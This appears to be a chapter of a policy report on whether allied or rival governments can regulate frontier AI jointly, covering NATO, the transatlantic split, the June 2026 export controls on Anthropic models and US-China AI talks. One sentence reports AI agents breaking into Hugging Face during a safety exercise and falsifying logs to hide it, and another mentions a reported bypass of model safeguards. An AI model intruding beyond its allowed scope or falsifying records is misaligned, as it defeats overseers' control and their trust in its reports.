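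### Limits of the nuclear analogy

A handful of agreements between the same two rivals is a small sample, and the agreements weren't independent, since the same diplomats often worked on several treaties and each negotiation built on the last. The Cold War record can refute the claim that rivals must be politically aligned to reach agreements, but it can't show how often they succeed when they try.

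People also remember the treaties better than the talks that failed. A chronology published by Time in the 1960s called the test ban negotiations wearisome and listed one rejected proposal after another. When the Western powers suggested arms regulation in 1951, the Soviet foreign minister said he had laughed all night. McDonnell guards against this bias by including failures, but he still chose which cases to study. A fair count would include every serious proposal since 1945, even the many that never reached negotiations, and would make cooperation between rivals look possible but unusual.

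AI also differs from warheads in ways that make several of these precedents less encouraging. Governments owned the warheads, and private parties had no use for them. Private companies build most frontier models and sell access to the public, so a limit on AI would restrict firms and their customers in a way that SALT I did not. Military interests are another obstacle. Werbach thinks neither government would give up its own ability to use AI for cyberattacks or to recruit spies, however much it fears hostile use of the same methods.

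AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. Missile silos stay in place for decades, so a treaty that took six years to negotiate still covered the weapons it was meant to limit. Six years ago, no company had released a chatbot like ChatGPT. Negotiators could follow the example of the test ban and quickly agree on whatever is easy to verify, but they would have to revisit the text often, much as the US and Soviet navies met for yearly reviews.

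Deciding what to count may be the hardest problem. SALT I limited launchers because satellites could see them. Both superpowers then put several warheads on each missile, so warhead numbers rose steeply while launchers stayed within the limits. A cap on computing power would invite the same response, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same chips. Models could therefore keep improving even if inspectors found full compliance.

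## Agreements between allies: NATO and the transatlantic record on AI

The transatlantic record suggests that political alignment is not enough to produce joint AI regulation. The United States and its European allies have promised to defend each other since 1949, and much of Europe's economy runs on American software, but they have no common rules on AI. They disagree about whether AI needs binding rules, and in June 2026 Washington cut its allies off from some of the most capable American models for over two weeks.

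### How NATO makes common rules

NATO's members never vote. They talk until they reach a decision that all of them can accept, at every level from the governing council down to the technical committees, and sometimes they agree to disagree (NATO, 2023). For the most part, the treaty doesn't require consensus. The Swedish Defence Research Agency describes it as a practice that became a core part of NATO's culture (FOI, 2024). Some US senators proposed abolishing it in 2003, after the allies fell out over the war in Iraq, but it survived. Consensus gives every member a veto, and Sweden, which applied to join in May 2022, had to wait almost two years because Turkey and Hungary withheld their approval.

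Many of the allies' common rules are technical standards for things like ammunition sizes, aerial refueling and the format of shared intelligence. According to NATO's *Standardization* (2022), the allies have agreed on hundreds of them, and a member can commit to a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation". A 1997 NATO handbook adds that a proposal can become a standard once several members ratify it, and that each country is responsible for implementing it. NATO monitors progress and encourages members that fall behind.

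NATO's AI strategy is looser still. The first version, which NATO defense ministers agreed on in October 2021, set six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off) and the reduction of bias. NATO's summary of the July 2024 revision mentions frontier models and plans for a shared network of testing centers, but much of it is about adopting AI faster. The strategy covers only defense, so it gives NATO no power over the companies that train frontier models or over what they sell to civilians.

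Even within defense, the allies don't fully agree. In the Los Angeles Times' *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* (2025), Max Bergmann, an analyst at a Washington think tank, described "some division within the alliance" over AI regulation and safety. He said Americans want to win a race against China, while Europeans mainly want to deter Russia.

Little of this would help two states that are each other's main military concern. NATO's standards exist so that its members' forces can fight together, a purpose the United States and China don't share. One of the four aims of NATO's AI strategy is to guard against hostile uses of AI, which for the United States means Chinese uses above all. NATO also has no strong procedure for catching a member that ignores a standard. It can manage without one because an ally that ignores a standard mostly makes joint operations harder,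 including for itself, whereas a rival that ignored a limit on training frontier models would gain an advantage.

The United States and China could still use some of NATO's methods without forming an alliance. Each could accept a common safety standard with stated reservations, so that an objection to one clause would not block the whole text. They could also keep a shared dictionary like NATO's, which has more than 10,000 definitions.

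### Nuclear secrets between friends

The United States and Britain are about as close as two allies get, yet for twelve years American law largely kept them from sharing nuclear weapons secrets. British scientists had worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and in 1944 President Roosevelt secretly promised Winston Churchill that the collaboration would continue after the war. In August 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know of the promise, passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons secrets with any foreign country. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

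The United States and Britain both helped found NATO in 1949, but this didn't restore their exchange of nuclear weapons information. Talks about restoring it collapsed in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team in the wartime bomb project, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. His confession gave American officials reason to doubt that Britain could keep secrets, even if they trusted its government.

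Congress relented in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite the previous October, which suggested that its missiles could soon reach American cities, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended law let Washington share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified. The agreement the two countries signed that July is still in force.

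NATO was nine years old when the United States and Britain signed their 1958 nuclear agreement, so the alliance can't by itself explain the timing. The Soviet threat and Britain's ability to offer something in return explain it better. France was also a founding member of NATO and got no such agreement, which suggests that even a US-China alliance might not lead the two countries to share model weights. The 1958 agreement also covered sharing weapons technology, and neither country accepted a limit on its arsenal.

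### Embargoes on a common adversary

Allies have had more success denying technology to outsiders. From 1950 to 1994, Japan and nearly all NATO members coordinated an embargo on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris and had no founding treaty. Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country asked the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. Each country enforced the lists under its own law.

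The United States and its allies had a common enemy but different trading interests. In 1957, Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China that the United States had insisted on. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Even Margaret Thatcher's government backed the companies, and Reagan gave up within months. Around the same time, a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

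CoCom closed after the Soviet Union collapsed, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) report that the arrangement has been unable to make decisions since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This supports putting political alignment first, since a group that decides by consensus can become deadlocked when its members become enemies.

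The modern counterpart to CoCom is the set of controls on equipment for making advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is far ahead of its competitors in lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Japan is another major supplier of chipmaking equipment. The United States tightened its export controls on China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan adopted similar controls in 2023.

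According to Calcara and Meyers, Washington pushed the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China over the company's objections. It later reportedly proposed using a law that lets it control foreign products made with American technology if the Netherlands did not tighten its rules further. Some European policymakers suspected the United States of protecting its own toolmakers, because several regularly received licenses to sell to China. American officials could answer that ASML was earning a growing share of its revenue there.

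The United States and the European Union (EU) coordinated controls more smoothly on Russia than on China because they feared Russia about equally. After the 2022 invasion, they drew up a common list of goods to keep from the Russian military and coordinated their lists of sanctioned companies. Europeans saw Russia as a direct threat, while EU members still disagree about China.

The United States and China could cooperate in this way only against a third party, such as a terrorist group. The controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are aimed at China itself, so they are an obstacle in its talks with Washington.

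### Europe's AI Act and American policy

The EU adopted its AI Act, a binding law, in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The United States has no comparable federal law. *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025) finds that the two sides have broadly similar goals, including managing AI risks. But the EU favors binding law, while American governments of both parties have preferred voluntary frameworks and separate oversight of each industry.

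Friction also predates Trump's second term. Under President Biden, the two sides had a joint council on trade and technology with a working group on AI, but Calcara and Meyers consider coordination limited even then. They say the low point was probably Biden's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states, all NATO members, faced stricter licensing than many of their neighbors. European leaders worried that the rule would split the EU's single market. Trump rescinded it that May, arguing mainly that it burdened American industry.

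The Trump administration was more openly hostile to European regulation. Vice President Vance criticized it in a speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* describes the speech as setting the stage for a confrontational relationship. China signed the summit's closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined to. The statement only set out shared principles, but the split shows that countries don't always side with their allies on AI.

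The EU has since delayed parts of its law. For instance, some users of high-risk systems don't have to assess how those systems affect people's rights until December 2027. But the EU has refused to bargain over the law itself. In mid-2026, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told reporters that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

The best counterexample is a treaty on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. However, it exempts national security and leaves each government much choice in how to apply it to private companies. Biden's government signed it four months before leaving office, and a signature alone doesn't oblige a country to carry out a treaty.

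Europeans have kept seeking international agreement on AI. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and perhaps an international oversight body. In November, several of America's allies, but not the United States, signed a declaration stating that no country or company can manage all the risks alone (Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

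Later that month, the EU renewed its push for a global pact, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU had failed to persuade Trump, but the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers. EU officials therefore saw an opening in American domestic politics, even though relations with the US government had not improved.

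### Greenland and the cutoff of June 2026

In early 2026, the White House tried and failed to annex Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) calls this a turning point for European officials. Although the attempt had nothing to do with technology, it hardened their resolve to depend less on the United States. In June, the European Commission proposed a package of laws to support European chips, cloud services and AI infrastructure.

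Scott thinks distrust now blocks agreements that both sides need, such as one on how police can obtain electronic evidence from abroad. If he is right, good political relations do help, and a territorial dispute can spoil cooperation on an unrelated technical subject. The dispute over Taiwan could then do the same to US-China cooperation on AI.

The dispute over Greenland made cooperation harder, but it was not the original reason the United States and the EU lack common rules on AI. They disagreed over binding rules before the dispute began, and the diffusion rule came from Biden, who was much more popular with European governments than Trump. This weakens the objection that Europe is a poor test because the United States and the EU are no longer properly aligned.

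On June 12, the United States restricted access to the models themselves. The Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard of a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

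One legal ground for the order was the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The order made no exception for allies, so a British hospital needed a license just as a Chinese company did. On June 26, the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. According to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI, another American developer, had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

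Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that export controls are a blunt tool for this purpose. They regulate things that cross a border, but a frontier model can stay on American servers while people worldwide use it. Rules the allies had agreed on in advance might have been less disruptive. An official from the United Arab Emirates, another American partner, told Axios that partners wanted to apply similar standards together, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

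Being an ally brought some advantages. Britain was one of the few countries that could test Mythos early, according to IBTimes UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* reports that during the cutoff, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised the matter at a G7 summit while Anthropic's chief executive was in the room. American and European officials also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for advanced models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026).

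Still, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. European leaders remained worried about the cutoff as they prepared for a summit in Dublin that November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). At a meeting in Paris in December, von der Leyen named both the United States and China as countries that had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year (quoted in CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*).

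### Pax Silica

On June 23, with the controls on both models still in place, the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. The United States launched this group in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs and to rely less on China for them. XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica* reports that Jacob Helberg, Pax Silica's American architect, thought existing groups such as the G7 were poorly suited to the AI economy. The EU was thus willing to cooperate on supplies during a dispute over access to models.

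The EU gave up little by joining Pax Silica. The Commission confirmed that the founding declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. France was still a vocal skeptic and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

On November 15, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They called protecting sensitive technologies a shared endeavor and proposed five working groups, according to the State Department text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The groups would cover pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security. None of these topics obviously includes limits on what members' own companies may build.

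No EU country signed that day. EU governments had objected to vague definitions, to the American use of the term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last objection is the most relevant here, because European governments were ready to help protect the supply of chips but did not want the group to affect their AI laws. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* reported that the EU and three of its members were nevertheless expected to sign within days.

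Membership in Pax Silica doesn't stop countries from dealing with China. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and an AI organization that China launched in July 2026.

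### Similar rules without an agreement

American and European AI policy differs less in practice than in speeches. Joseph Dunne, a policy researcher, argued at a June 2026 conference that both sides started from the same concerns about trust, safety and competition, and that their technical standards overlap (summarized in GW Regulatory Studies Center, *How Wide is the Atlantic?*, 2026). American states have also begun to legislate somewhat like Europe, despite a Trump order meant to override state AI laws.

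| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | One binding law | No general federal law, but several state laws |
| Serious incidents | The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act | New York requires frontier developers to report incidents |
| Outside checks | The strictest duties rest largely on companies' own declarations | Illinois requires independent safety audits |
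| Stopping a model | The Commission can take it off the market | The Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |

Illinois appears to go further than the EU on outside checks. By mid-2026, the federal government was asking companies to delay releases, and Axios called the result an ad hoc licensing regime.

Public opinion doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Andreas Jungherr, a German political scientist at the same conference, described a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about military and police use of AI. Germans and Americans gave similar answers, and both were mainly wary of weapons that kill without human control. The evidence for convergence is fairly thin because it comes from a summary of two talks, but Scott also sees the two sides moving closer on AI governance while their rhetoric gets worse.

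These laws show convergence without joint regulation, since the states that passed them did not negotiate them with Brussels and could repeal them without breaking any commitment. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American and Chinese documents overlap in much the same way. After seven decades of alliance, the Atlantic partners are therefore less far ahead of the United States and China on parallel domestic rules than one might expect.

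### What an alliance adds

An alliance makes sensitive work easier to share. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested frontier models before their release. NATO's communications agency now uses OpenAI's advanced models for cyber defense, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Washington would be very unlikely to approve the same access for a Chinese military agency. The allies also have secure channels and officials who have worked together for years, so they can share findings about a dangerous capability without first negotiating how.

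Allies also have less reason to fear attack from one another. No European government is demanding to inspect American bases for undeclared AI chips. If the United States and the European Union wanted to limit the training of frontier models, they could probably verify the limit with much less intrusive inspections than rivals would need.

The United States and its allies haven't agreed on binding limits for frontier AI, because the American government doesn't want them and the alliance gives the other members no way to change its position. The evidence covers only a few years and comes mostly from one presidency. A different administration might quickly sign an agreement with the EU, but it would do so because Americans had changed their minds about regulation. If China became an ally and proposed binding limits, the United States might well refuse, as it has refused the EU.

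## US-China diplomacy on AI, 2023 to 2026

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in 2024, stopped for two years and resumed in 2026. Relations were very bad in the middle of this period and unusually warm at the end, which allows a rough test of whether a lack of political alignment is the main obstacle to joint regulation. If it is, agreements should get stronger as relations improve.

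| Episode | State of relations | Level of joint regulation reached | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Recovering after a bad year | An agreement to hold talks | Talks six months later |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Tense, partly over chips | Level 1: one round of talks | No second round for two years |
| Lima, November 2024 | Calm but cool | Level 2: a principle on nuclear weapons | No formal talks on AI in 2025 |
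| Trade conflict, 2025 | Worst in decades | None | A truce in October |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Warming | An agreement to hold talks | Talks four months later |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Warm between the leaders | Level 1: talks and a planned incident channel | A second round planned for November |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Warm, with new disputes over chips | Level 2 at most, and unwritten | An action plan still to be drafted |

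Warmer relations in 2026 brought more meetings but no stronger rules. The most specific principle both governments have put in writing dates from 2024, when relations were cooler. Seven episodes are a small sample, and the effect of relations is hard to isolate because the American president and AI technology changed over the same period.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The United States had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that February and tightened its export controls on advanced chips in October.

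The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The American delegation raised what it called China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry. Washington regarded its chip controls as a national security matter, separate from talks on AI safety. Beijing considered them the most important US policy on Chinese AI and saw little sense in leaving them out. The two sides issued separate accounts and no joint statement. After senior officials met in Beijing that August, China mentioned a second round at a suitable time, but none took place under Biden.

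When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. The agreement came a year after the Woodside summit, and neither side changed its policy on chips or Taiwan during that year.

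The United States and China gave up little by making this commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022, and it is hard to see why any leader would want to hand this decision to a machine. Nobody can check whether either rival is keeping the commitment. Still, the two did agree on something AI must not do.

### How Taiwan and tariffs stopped talks

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by suspending contacts between the US and Chinese militaries, according to Kommersant's *Си Цзиньпин призвал к сотрудничеству ВС Китая и США для урегулирования кризисов*. China also broke off talks on climate change, which had nothing to do with Taiwan. The climate talks resumed within months, but military contacts remained largely suspended until the Woodside summit in November 2023.

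In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. It did not announce a suspension of the AI talks, which seem to have lapsed through delay, an American election and then the trade conflict.

Breaking off talks is an easy way for Beijing to protest, but it removes the channel when a misunderstanding is most likely. The United States and the Soviet Union handled this better with their Incidents at Sea agreement, holding its yearly review even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An AI channel would be more useful if Washington and Beijing promised in advance to keep it open during a crisis over Taiwan, since that is the crisis most likely to close it.

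Tariffs strained relations in 2025, temporarily reaching triple digits on both sides, according to Commersant. China also announced broad export controls on rare earth minerals that October. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that relations had been at their lowest point in about half a century.

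Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year trade truce in South Korea on October 30, 2025. China promised to end its retaliation against American chip companies and effectively remove its controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The truce also suspended the American "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). After the truce, the two countries still had no official talks on AI.

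### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the diplomatic process on AI. Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, poultry and soybeans and doesn't mention AI, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the planned talks among the three most important achievements of the summit.

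Trump told reporters on the flight home from Beijing that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two governments signed nothing on AI, and The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* points out that they had never publicly agreed on what such guardrails would cover.

Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. According to relative-gains theory, rivals should agree on this kind of subject. China's official announcement gave no agenda, but before the summit its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety.

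Fear of Anthropic's Mythos model may have done as much as diplomacy to revive the talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks the model's limited release was partly responsible for the momentum. Beijing at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. It then began to worry that American firms would hold powerful cyberattack tools that China had no way to prepare its networks for. If Lee is right, China wanted to talk partly because it distrusted the United States, and someone comparing periods of warm and cold relations would wrongly attribute the resulting cooperation to better relations.

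### The first round, and the incident channel

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. On September 20, he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade negotiations, and the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

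The presidents met in Washington a few days later, and the White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to set up an incident channel. It also said that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

The White House promised another exchange by November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a second round for November 27 and were discussing its agenda and participants. It is unclear whether that round took place. In the first round, the two governments agreed to build a channel and to meet again. They have not published a definition of an incident, a list of contacts or a joint text on risks.

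In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Exchanging test methods would go further than a telephone line, because each government would learn what the other considers dangerous. If both governments then required the tests, the exchange could also lead to parallel domestic rules.

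The channel itself needs more preparation than its description suggests. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo sets out what would have to happen:

- Each government requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents to it.
- The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.
- Technical staff on both sides handle the reports, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes.

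The first step toward joint regulation is domestic regulation, which the United States lacks at the federal level. A government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company hasn't disclosed, so even the lowest level of joint regulation depends on national rules, which neither détente nor an alliance would create.

Triolo's example of a trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. In a similar incident elsewhere, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson adds that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting the control of nuclear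 weapons.

Under Triolo's threshold, officials might exchange messages several times a year and get used to working together. Under Sisson's, the line might never carry a real warning, and nobody would know whether it worked. To find out, governments could test the line regularly with minor incidents.

Placing the AI talks under the trade consultations helps because Bessent and He meet often, have authority from their presidents, and already run a joint Board of Trade, which first met by video on November 13. But the trade truce now runs only until January 10, 2027, and if it collapses, the officials responsible for AI safety will also be fighting over tariffs.

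### A military memorandum that Washington delayed

After the Washington summit, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Crisis communication matters for AI because a malfunctioning system could look like an attack, as Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned before the May summit.

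The delay since then has come largely from the American side. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, sources told the South China Morning Post that China had proposed the memorandum and wanted it badly, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. A working group from both militaries met in Washington on November 2 and 3 and discussed additional channels. Existing arrangements, such as the two countries' agreement on maritime safety consultations, are suited to a collision between ships or aircraft, not to a crisis over Taiwan.

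This reverses the usual American complaint that China refuses to keep military lines open. Three parts of one government also could not agree on what they wanted, which shows that internal disagreement, and not only hostility, can hold up an agreement.

### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

On November 19, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

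According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Bessent may have described a real understanding, or he may have mistaken a general remark for a promise.

If the understanding is real, it is much broader than the Lima statement, which applies only to nuclear weapons, but also much vaguer. A soldier who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision, and nobody has said which military actions are "major". Some ship defenses can already fire at incoming missiles without human approval for each shot, because a human would be too slow.

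Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without clear limits, Liao said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever AI recommends. Both militaries are tempted to do this, and more so if they think the other already does. An oral promise is therefore weak protection, at least until the two sides write down what it covers.

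Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, had made a more careful proposal to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and working out detailed rules for assessing risk. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses to forbid.

The two leaders were friendly. Trump told Xi that their countries were "never going to have a problem" while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That is not very reassuring, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, which might outlast his presidency if it contains specific commitments.

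### Chips as a bargaining issue

The dispute that divided the delegations in Geneva is still unresolved, although the United States has loosened some of its chip export controls. Just before the Beijing summit, it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. The H200 is one generation behind the chips that the United States still bars Nvidia from selling to China.

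The conditions are elaborate. The Next Web lists them:

- Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sells in the United States.
- A laboratory with headquarters in the United States checks every shipment.
- Buyers certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes.
- A quarter of the revenue goes to the United States.

No chips had arrived by the end of the summit, and Beijing had held up earlier purchases as well. Lee explains that Chinese AI companies want the computing power, while security officials fear that buying American chips will keep China dependent on them. This complicates any plan to trade chips for safety commitments, because China may not value the chips enough to give up much for them.

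The checks on the H200 also resemble a small part of what a verified limit on AI would require, but they only let American authorities learn where the chips go, without giving China any information about American data centers. Beijing would have good reason to demand the same information in return before accepting similar checks in a treaty.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Through remote access, a company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and on the day of the summit a commerce ministry spokesman said China "firmly opposes" recent American restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain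 trade communication at all levels*. The presidents still met, and Xi called for cooperation on AI safety. Beijing had suspended talks in 2022 and 2024 in response to provocations over Taiwan, so it seems to tolerate new chip controls better than support for Taiwan.

Taiwan therefore remains the larger danger to the AI dialogue. Before the September summit, the Trump administration delayed announcing a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island, which may have helped keep the talks going. If the sale goes ahead, Beijing will have to choose between keeping its new channels open and suspending talks, its usual form of protest.

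### Doubts about sincerity, complaints about containment

Many Americans suspect that China wants talks mainly to gain time. In *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), CSIS, a Washington think tank, interprets Beijing's new language about "strategic stability" as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a leaked intelligence assessment that China was exploiting the war with Iran at American expense, even as the presidents celebrated their friendship.

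Chinese officials and scholars suspect that Americans use safety as an excuse to hold China back. On November 13, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and opposed turning everything into a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanging incident reports and methods of evaluating models, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States defines alone. She also worries about new barriers to open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

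Each side has evidence for its view. Chinese negotiators brought up export controls in Geneva, and Beijing has repeatedly broken off talks in protest. The United States restricts Chinese AI and tightened those restrictions three days before a friendly summit. China also restricts technology. It has used rare earths as leverage and blocked Meta's purchase of an AI company with Chinese founders.

The AI dialogue can't settle who is right, because it requires so little of either side. China would agree to talks and an incident channel even if it only wanted to gain time, and the United States would do the same even if it only wanted to contain China. A significant concession would reveal more. For example, China could let outsiders test its best models, or the United States could relax a control in return for a safety measure it could check. Neither has done so.

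### Texts that both governments signed

The two countries have also dealt with AI in larger groups. Their choices there follow the state of their relationship even less closely.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| American-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No |
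| American-led UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese-led UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China both backed five of these nine texts. They endorsed the one in The Hague twelve days after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, when the two governments were barely speaking. Three years later, during a trade truce, neither signed its successor in A Coruña.

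None of the nine has an enforcement mechanism, so all are at level 2. Two rivals can sign the same declaration because each interprets it in its own way. Signing is also easier because the other signatories share the credit and neither president has to be seen conceding to the other.

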